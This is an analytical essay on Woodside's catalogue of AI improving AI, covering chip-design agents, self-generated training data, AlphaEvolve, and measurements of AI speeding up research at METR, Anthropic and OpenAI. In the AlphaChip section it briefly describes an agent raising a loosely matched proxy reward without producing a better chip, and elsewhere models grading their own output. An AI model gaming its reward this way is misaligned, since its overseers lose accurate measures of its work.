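# Thomas Woodside's "Examples of AI Improving AI" as evidence on recursive self-improvement

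## How the catalogue was compiled and what it lists

Thomas Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023) is a public table of cases in which researchers used AI systems to build or improve AI systems. It is hosted by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The catalogue began in July 2022 as a spreadsheet linked from a blog post and grew to 39 entries. Its last-updated date is October 2, 2023. A typical entry is a research paper in which one machine-learning system designs part of a chip, writes training data or tunes another system. Such papers are ordinary engineering individually, but together they bear on the old question of whether progress in AI will make further progress faster.

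The question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *AIs accelerating AI research*, found this picture too all-or-nothing, because researchers can hand a little of their work to today's models and more to each later generation, long before any single machine outperforms them at everything.

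Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase in two very different senses. The broad sense covers any contribution by AI to better AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it this way in May 2026, when it reported that the AI company Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research. In the strict sense, AI does all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserved the phrase for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said, "We are not there yet". Because they use different definitions, the two publications can seem to conflict about whether recursive self-improvement was happening at Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already defined it in another way. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his definition requires that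 a system get better at improving, not merely better at its tasks.

Woodside uses the broad sense throughout. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses it, describing weak, non-autonomous loops of improvement as "arguably already at play". Two of its examples, chip design and the automated search for network designs, were on Woodside's first list.

### Two blog posts and a web page

That first list appeared in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. It opens with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Woodside credited earlier versions of this idea to the researcher Eric Drexler, to Jack Clark's newsletter and to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He objected that people still talked of preparing for the day when recursive self-improvement "kicks in", as if none had happened yet.

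Seven examples followed, three of them dated 2016. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo had improved by playing against themselves, some researchers had used one neural network to work out the design of another, and AI had made the cooling of data centres more efficient. The other four dated from 2021 and 2022:

- GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, some of whom presumably work on AI
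- Google's use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve its AI chips
- NVIDIA's use of neural networks to design more efficient graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run
- neural networks that helped to optimise a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions

Woodside granted that none of this resembles the usual scenario of a single system improving itself unaided. People had to make each method work, and he thought their slowness was currently holding back any sudden jump. He told readers who found the list underwhelming that the start of an exponential often feels that way. That is a forecast, and seven cases are not enough to show whether this is the start of an exponential or a run of useful tools. Readers argued in the comments over whether the cases favoured a slow or a fast takeoff, meaning a gradual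 or an abrupt move from modestly useful AI to AI far beyond human ability.

The second post, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), came out at the end of December and listed eleven examples from that year. More than half involved language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code, whereas the July list had included only one, Copilot. In one December example, from Google Research and Stanford, researchers had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it further on that reasoning. In another, from Anthropic, language models replaced humans in giving feedback on a model's answers. Woodside remarked that feeding the outputs of language models back into language models had become common and would probably continue.

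Five of the eleven examples came from Google, not counting one from DeepMind, which had the same parent company. Woodside also remarked that Google had perhaps not declared that it was aiming for artificial general intelligence, but it was publishing a lot of work in which AI sped up AI, and people who watched only the laboratories with that declared aim would miss it.

The table had its own page at the Center for AI Safety by April 12, 2023, when Woodside posted a link to it under Cotra's essay. The page lists Woodside as author and thirteen other people as contributors, including Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. Woodside, who posted on the forum as ThomasW, wrote there that he had worked at the Center full time from its inception and then part time while finishing university. He was later a junior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),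 but the catalogue is not a CSET publication and carries only the Center for AI Safety's name.

### How a paper got onto the list

Woodside modelled his catalogue of AI improving AI on a spreadsheet by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who collects cases of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want. Anyone could submit a paper. Each paper got one line, with a number, a short description, a link to the source, the publication date, the authors, their affiliation and the submitter, who was the first person to bring the paper to Woodside's attention. A typical entry, number 38, has the description "LLMs used for genetic algorithm to generate LLM prompts". Language models varied and recombined the instructions given to language models, and the algorithm kept the best ones. The entry lists DeepMind as the affiliation and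 Zach Stein-Perlman as the submitter.

Woodside warned readers on the page not to treat the list as exhaustive, because such uses can appear in many branches of AI and he and his contributors could not review every recent paper. He published no criterion for inclusion beyond the general idea, and the posts suggest that he applied it generously. He included Google's study of code completion because some of the engineers who benefited "are presumably working in AI". The December post also lists a Google paper on compilers, although Woodside thought it "less obviously accelerating AI". He included it because PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, used an earlier version of the same compiler and might therefore benefit from the work.

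Only six people besides Woodside supplied the December examples, and all six are among the page's thirteen contributors. Stein-Perlman sent in three of the ten most recently published papers in the table. The catalogue therefore records what a small group of readers happened to come across. This limits what one can infer from its contents, though it is no fault in a volunteer project.

Woodside said he made the catalogue mostly for forecasting. He was replying to a commenter on the July post who had shared the list with DeepMind's safety researchers and suggested three uses: persuading sceptics that recursive self-improvement is real, forecasting AI progress, and working out how to slow it down. The relevant papers were scattered across separate research areas, and Woodside doubted that researchers were tracking them as a group. Outreach was a lesser aim, intended for people who already cared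 about AI risk, although anyone can read the web page. He did not want someone to show the list to a good machine-learning researcher working on a harmless application, announce that human-level AI was coming soon, and so draw that researcher into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more powerful. The examples themselves worried him less because they were all public already.

### Four kinds of entry

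The table has no column for the kind of contribution AI made, though its entries vary a good deal. An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, suggests a workable way to divide them into four kinds.

Some entries concern the inputs to AI development, such as chips, energy and data. NVIDIA, for instance, used reinforcement learning to generate nearly 13,000 circuits in its newest GPUs of 2022. In other entries, AI helps researchers and engineers who remain in charge of the work. Google, for example, found that code completion made its engineers more productive. AI can also do part of the research in place of people. In a paper from April 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 searches for good neural-network designs, a task that human researchers would otherwise do. The remaining kind is direct recursion, and the standard example is AlphaGo's play against itself.

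According to the 2023 forum answer, self-play was striking but had not generalised beyond such cases. That judgment is now dated. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026, describes self-play as an active area of research on language models. In this research, a model sets its own problems and trains on its attempts to solve them.

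The survey also helps clarify what gets better, which the four-way division does not address. Two neighbouring entries in Woodside's table show the difference. In entry 26, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers. In entry 39, a decision transformer, a network that picks actions much as a language model picks words, generates data on which its developers retrain the base model, in a loop. Both count as AI improving AI. But rewriting answers leaves the model unchanged, and the gain, as Chen and colleagues put it, evaporates when the episode ends. Retraining changes the model itself, so the next round can start from a better model. Only retraining has the shape of a feedback loop, in which one gain helps produce the next, but the catalogue lists both entries the same way, with one line each.

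### What one line per paper leaves out

Krakovna's format suits her subject better than it suits Woodside's. A few good examples are enough to show a doubter that AI systems game their goals, but judging whether AI is speeding up AI development requires amounts, and the table has no column for them. The December post reports that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to find more efficient methods of matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. Readers have to consult the paper to learn how much more efficient the methods are and how much computing power was needed.

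The catalogue also lacks failed attempts. A team that tried to automate part of its research and gave up would hardly describe the result as AI improving AI, and might not publish it at all. Without these cases, readers can't tell from the catalogue how often such attempts succeed.

The entries also don't record whether the gain ever reached a later system. A published method may go straight into the next generation of models, or nobody may use it again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI assists research from the claim that better AI strengthens this assistance, and points out that evidence for the first does not establish the second. Saving effort at one stage also may not shorten the whole development cycle. With a few exceptions, such as the retraining loop in entry 39, Woodside's entries are evidence only that AI assists research.

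These gaps matter most for forecasting, Woodside's main purpose. A forecaster would want to count entries by date to see whether the pace is increasing, but the count also rises when someone looks harder or when more AI papers are published overall. Entries were also added haphazardly. Entry 39, apparently the last added, is a paper from June 2023, older than the papers in entries 36, 37 and 38. Nine of the ten most recently published papers involve language models, compared with one of the seven examples in July 2022. That probably reflects a real shift in the field, though the submitters' reading habits will have had some influence. A commenter on the December post worried that published papers cover only a fraction of current work and lag somewhat behind it. The list may therefore overstate the effect of the work it includes and still miss the most important cases, inside companies that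 do not publish.

### Who used it, and what came after

Writers on AI risk soon cited the catalogue. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Woodside co-wrote, cites it to support the statement that AI "is increasingly automating parts of the research process". The list is strong evidence that AI automates parts of the process but weaker evidence that it increasingly does so, for the reasons just given. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, lists it in its references beside papers on code completion, AI feedback and chip design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, cites a 2023 work by Woodside, most likely the catalogue, for the expectation that such systems will gain more autonomy and authority over AI research. A list of past cases can illustrate that expectation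 but provides little evidence for it.

Woodside does not seem to have updated the catalogue since October 2, 2023, the date still shown on a copy of the page stored in November 2025. Academic surveys have since covered the subject on a scale that volunteers could hardly match, and Chen and colleagues supply some of what the catalogue lacked. They sort papers by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcome, or nobody. Nearly all of their 1,250 papers fall in the middle group. They acknowledge that their collection is a sample, that a single annotator did the classifying and correcting, and that 74% of the papers date from 2026, too recent for anyone to know which will last. They also concede, as the commenter had told Woodside in 2022, that outsiders can observe the most advanced work, inside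 the leading AI companies, only through what those companies choose to publish.

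## Entries on chip design, training data and automated search

The papers report improvement sizes that the catalogue leaves out, and these vary greatly. A 25% saving on a circuit and a 1% saving on a training run both count as "AI improving AI", though the 1% saving may be worth far more.

### Arithmetic circuits at NVIDIA

A GPU contains huge numbers of small circuits that add, count and encode binary numbers, and many of them are prefix circuits. To add two 64-bit numbers, an adder must work out which columns carry a one into the next, and it can combine the partial answers in many orders. A prefix graph describes one such order, with a node wherever two partial answers are combined. Extra nodes can let the circuit do more of this work at once, which makes it faster but larger. Engineers want the smallest circuit for each speed, but there are too many possible graphs to try them all.

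*PrefixRL* (2022), by researchers at NVIDIA, treats this search as a game in which an agent adds or deletes one node of the graph with each move. Software then repairs the graph so that it still computes correctly, converts it into gates and wires, and passes these to a synthesis tool to optimise the physical circuit. The agent's reward is the reduction in the finished circuit's area and delay. A neural network estimates how much each possible move will eventually improve each measure. The researchers gave the agents no human designs to copy. They trained several agents with different weights on area and delay, which produced adders ranging from small to fast.

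For the same delay, the best of these adders took up 16.0% less area than existing designs at 32 bits and 30.2% less at 64 bits. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the one from a leading commercial tool. During the search, the synthesis tool needed about 35 seconds for every 64-bit candidate, each GPU needed 256 CPUs to keep it supplied with results, and training for the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU hours.

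The circuits did contribute to later AI systems. NVIDIA counted nearly 13,000 "instances" of AI-designed circuits in Hopper, its 2022 GPU generation, on which companies trained many of the language models of the next few years. An instance is one copy of a design, so there may be far fewer different designs than the catalogue's "nearly 13,000 circuits" suggests. The copies are also tiny. NVIDIA's example adder has an area of 31.4 square micrometres, and 13,000 of that size would cover about 0.4 of the chip's 814 square millimetres. Area is an imperfect guide to the circuits' value, because some may be larger and a slow adder can delay the circuits around it. NVIDIA gave no figure for the benefit to the whole GPU, but it must have been far below 25%.

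NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, was still citing the adder in March 2026. In the talk covered by *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, he also described NVCell, which redraws the 2,500 to 3,000 small standard layouts that NVIDIA needs whenever it adopts a new manufacturing process. Eight engineers used to spend about ten months on this, and NVCell does it overnight on one GPU. NVIDIA saves that time with every new process, while the adder is a narrower problem because any given delay has a minimum possible area. Adder designs are still improving, though. *PrefixAgent* (2025), which uses a language model, reports up to 11.3% less area at 64 bits than the best method it was compared with. Dally said that designing a whole GPU from a prompt was still a distant goal.

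### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Layout comes later in the design process, when engineers decide where everything goes. A chip block contains large components called macros, many of them memory, and up to millions of tiny standard cells. Long wires slow signals and use more power, and wires may not fit through crowded regions. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent at Google that placed the macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then arranged clusters of standard cells as if springs connected them. The agent received a reward only after this step, and the reward was higher for shorter wires and less congestion.

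Both quantities were quick estimates, because a commercial tool can take many hours to evaluate one layout properly and the agent needed hundreds of thousands of examples. The estimated wire length for each set of connected components, for instance, is the width plus the height of the smallest box that encloses the set.

Older methods start afresh on every chip, but this agent was first trained on other chip blocks, a step called pre-training. The team hoped for "a symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI", with each speeding up the other. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues then reported in *Nature* (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021) that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

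Outsiders could not check this directly, because Google kept its test blocks private and released only part of the code. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and reported in 2023 that the method did not beat existing ones. In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined that result with an unpublished evaluation from inside Google. He concluded that the method was slower than commercial software and simulated annealing, and that it produced worse layouts than either of them or human designers. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that tries random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, published a version of the paper in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

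Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They pointed out that Markov had co-written the unpublished evaluation and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he had disclosed neither. Their main target was the San Diego study, which had skipped pre-training. They likened this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On one public processor design, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. They also objected that the San Diego group had stopped training too early, tested on older chip technology, and gathered experience with 26 parallel processes where Google used 512. *Nature* had investigated Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum in September 2024.

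The complaint about pre-training was a strong one, and it was testable once Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper they have since revised with results up to November 2025, ran that model. They also doubled the training, raised the number of experience-gathering processes to 256 and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. The outcome hardly changed:

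- On nine test cases, a commercial tool from Cadence gave the shortest wiring in eight, and annealing won the other.
- Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own reward in six of the nine, though AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing, also in six.
- Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases on the larger designs.
- For one large design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing 896 and the Cadence tool fewer than three.

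Cheng and colleagues also found a likely reason. Among good layouts of one design, the estimate used as the reward was only loosely related to the final wire length and almost unrelated to timing. An agent can therefore greatly increase its reward without producing a much better chip.

These tests cannot show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, whose blocks it was trained on. The evidence for that comes from Google. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in its successor, Trillium. They write that AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties, in a blind internal study in 2020, but that software licences prevent them from publishing the comparison. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip's lead over the human layout team grew with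 each TPU generation.

The dispute was still unsettled in 2026. Google had published no results on the public test designs, and the journal had attached an expression of concern to Markov's article while it investigated the article's content and disclosures. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats expert quality as a goal still to reach, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts over using simple estimates. Investors were more confident, and put $300 million into Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google to found, at a valuation of $4 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reported in January. The company has since trained a language model to run its chip-design platform, according to its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*.

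There is little reason to doubt that AlphaChip, an AI system, laid out parts of chips that train AI, so its entry in the catalogue is accurate in that sense. How much it sped up AI progress depends on what Google would otherwise have used. If a commercial tool would have produced equally good layouts in minutes, AlphaChip did not speed up progress, however many of its layouts shipped.

### Language models that write training data

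Training data is a more direct way for one model to improve the next. The last item in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* is Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues posted in December 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions, and OpenAI had improved it with examples and ratings from paid workers. Wang's team wrote only 175 tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, had it invent new ones, and then had it write the inputs and answers. They discarded tasks that were too similar to existing ones or needed something other than text, such as an image. They added the rest to the pool from which they drew the next examples.

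This produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. After training on them, GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 of OpenAI's own instruction-following version. The team checked a sample and found that only 54% of the examples were correct in every part. GPT-3 probably learned to use abilities it already had when asked, rather than learning much about the world from such material, and a model can make that gain only once. The team did not have the improved model write a new set of data.

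Entry 36 in the catalogue, by Xian Li and colleagues at Meta, repeats part of the loop. The method starts from about 500,000 passages that people had already put on the web, and a language model guesses an instruction that each passage would answer. The model then grades the pairs, and the team trains it on the best ones. In a second round, the improved model does a better job of grading the same pairs, and the team retrains on its new selection.

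Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, also at Meta, took the idea further in January 2024 and measured every round. Their model wrote answers and graded them, and they trained it on the resulting preferences. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another language model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Two gains of about five points each are too few to show whether improvement would have continued or faded. The answers also became much longer, and language models used as judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

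Repetition can also do harm, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Because every sample misses some rare material, each model produced a narrower range of text than the one before, and it also added errors of its own. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original text in the training data prevented most of the damage.

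Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody trains models this way, since developers add generated text to their existing data instead of replacing it. When they let the data accumulate, the errors stopped growing. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error rise in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulating it keeps the error below a fixed limit. This is a good answer to the fear of inevitable collapse, but it is no reason to expect improvement, which requires some way to separate good output from bad.

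Leading laboratories now rely on such filters. For R1, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a partly trained model attempt reasoning problems, kept about 600,000 good solutions, and retrained the underlying model on them and about 200,000 other examples. The answer to a mathematics problem or the behaviour of a program can be checked without trusting the model that produced it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made more modest use of generated text for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, rewording good existing text so that the model could learn more from it. The self-play methods in Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey go further than either, because the model also sets the problems.

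### Automated search, from GPT-4 to AlphaEvolve

In two entries from spring 2023, researchers handed some of their decisions to AI. Mingkai Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of possible neural-network layers and asked for a good combination. They measured the resulting network's accuracy, gave GPT-4 the result and asked for a better design. After a few rounds, its designs came close to the best known ones on standard benchmarks. But people had chosen the possible layers, and GPT-4's training data may have included material about these benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence that it could design something new.

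AutoML-GPT, a system by Shujian Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, covered more of the process. Woodside lists the paper as using language models "to help automate ML experiments". The system turns descriptions of a dataset and a model into a prompt, and the language model proposes how to prepare the data, which network to use and how to train it. The language model also predicts how training would go and adjusts the settings accordingly. This avoids the need for real training runs, but a wrong prediction can go unnoticed. Neither paper reports that its designs went into a later language model.

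Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, did have such an effect. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's family of language models, generates changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the most promising versions go into the prompts for the next changes. AlphaEvolve can continue for thousands of rounds because no person has to judge the results.

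One program that AlphaEvolve found assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It had been in use for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another made an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. As with NVIDIA's adders, a large improvement to a small part did little for the whole. Saving 1% of a very expensive training run is still worthwhile, but it would take about 69 further cuts of that size to halve the training time.

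AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has helped to train later versions of it. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of this feedback loop takes months. AlphaEvolve also worked on NVIDIA's original problem, proposing a simplification to an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that in April 2026 a startup's AI agents designed an entire processor from a 219-word specification. The processor was roughly as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011, but the startup tested the design only in simulation.

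### Which gains could feed on themselves

Most of these gains were one-off. A smaller adder or a faster routine keeps saving area or time as long as people use it, but it does not make the next improvement easier to find. NVIDIA and Google can repeat the search on each new manufacturing process or chip, and they have reason to do so even if no round builds on the last.

AlphaChip comes closer to a feedback loop because it trains on earlier blocks before it lays out new ones. It gains experience of layouts this way, but nobody has shown that the faster TPUs made AlphaChip itself better. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, which makes Gemini cheaper to train but not necessarily better at suggesting code. Only the work on training data changed the model that had produced the improvement, and the gains depended on how well a person or system could tell good output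 from bad. A language model that grades its own essays has no measure comparable to those NVIDIA's agent had for every adder it built, so it may just learn to write what it already rates highly.

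## Entries on writing code, and how far AI now speeds up AI research

NVIDIA's engineers could measure a finished adder directly. A coding assistant is harder to judge because its benefit depends on how long the same programmer would have taken without it. Woodside had no such comparison for GitHub Copilot, the first coding tool in the catalogue, and offered only an anecdote. A later entry, which he listed in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, was a Google study that included such a comparison.

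### Code completion at Google

*ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022), by Tabachnyk and Nikolov, describes a tool that suggests how to finish the line an engineer is typing. A small language model proposes the text, and an older rule-based program removes suggestions that would not compile. More than 10,000 Google developers used the tool over three months, in eight programming languages. Compared with a control group, their time between one build or test of a program and the next fell by 6%. This result is given at 90% confidence, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Accepted suggestions made up about 3% of new code, counted in characters.

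The sample was large, but it covered Google's programmers in general, and Woodside could only presume that some of them worked on AI. The 6% saving also applies only to the cycle of writing and testing code. Engineers also spend time on design, review and discussion, so the saving on their whole job was probably smaller.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a much larger effect for Copilot. Programmers in that trial had to write a small web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. This short, self-contained exercise suits an assistant whose training data included many similar programs. Engineers at AI companies more often change large existing programs.

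### METR's trials and survey

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied conditions closer to such work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

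The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and it used tools from early 2025. People who know a project well may also gain less from AI help than newcomers do. But the developers' mistake about their own speed matters for every later figure based on self-reports.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

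METR considers both results likely underestimates. More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

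Surveys avoid that problem but share the one from the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard saves the days it would have taken by hand, but might never have built it without AI, and the project may gain little from it.

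Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when METR was running its first trial, which found that developers were slower with AI. The survey covered a much wider range of people and work, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

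### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The leading companies report far larger figures. Anthropic says its Claude language models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

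Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, a straightforward reading of the median answer is that AI helped as much as giving every technical employee four hours of working time for every actual hour, including time for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

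METR had already objected to an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the model's risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The poll of 130 people had a larger sample, but its respondents still had to guess how they would have done without AI.

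One of Anthropic's tests measures speed-ups directly instead of relying on estimates. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. When engineers have already tuned the code, the gains can be tiny, like the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on training Gemini. Comparing models is more informative than any single result, and it shows very fast improvement on a narrow task with a clear score.

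The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the research it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, measures the research more directly. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

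According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to grade that product. Slightly generous grading could not explain the steep rise since February, but the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

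In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October OpenAI's agents, which write and run code, completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate varied greatly with the work: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

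An intern that fails at more than half of such tasks when left alone can still save a great deal of time if someone notices the failures, though checking for them also takes time. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten working days. The researcher spends five of them writing code and the other five choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI speeds up only the coding, the project changes as follows:

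| Effect of AI on coding | Days of coding | Days of other work | Total days | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 6% less time | 4.7 | 5 | 9.7 | 1.03 |
| 8 times as fast | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 times as fast | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.96 |
| Instant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Google's 6% would shorten the project by about 3%. An eightfold speed-up of coding would shorten it much more, but even instant coding would save little beyond that, because five days of other work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported in June that it had run into one form of it when its engineers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could review it.

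The example is too strict in assuming that a project needs a fixed amount of code. When code takes less time to write, researchers can write more of it, for instance to try more variants of an idea. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis that others at METR dispute, showed that a strict bottleneck does not fit Anthropic's figures. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had originally taken half the time, the amount of code could at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold.

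Kwa therefore used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If coding originally took a share β of researchers' time, and the amount of code rises by a factor M while other work stays the same, each researcher's output is multiplied by M to the power β. With eight times the code and a share of one half, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

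Progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not supply. To account for this, Kwa used Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of progress grows with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. The factor of 2.8 then shrinks to about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take researchers who are 3.5 times as fast. Eight times as much code may therefore less than double the pace of progress, even assuming each new line is worth as much as an old one.

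That last assumption is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. When Kwa corrected for this with a value from the middle of that range and assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, the gain per researcher fell from 2.8 to about 2. Staff may also write barely useful code because it has become easy or fun to produce. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone was about 2.5.

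### Choosing experiments

AI does now help with some of the other work. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 better in 51% of cases, and the answer from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better in 64%. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

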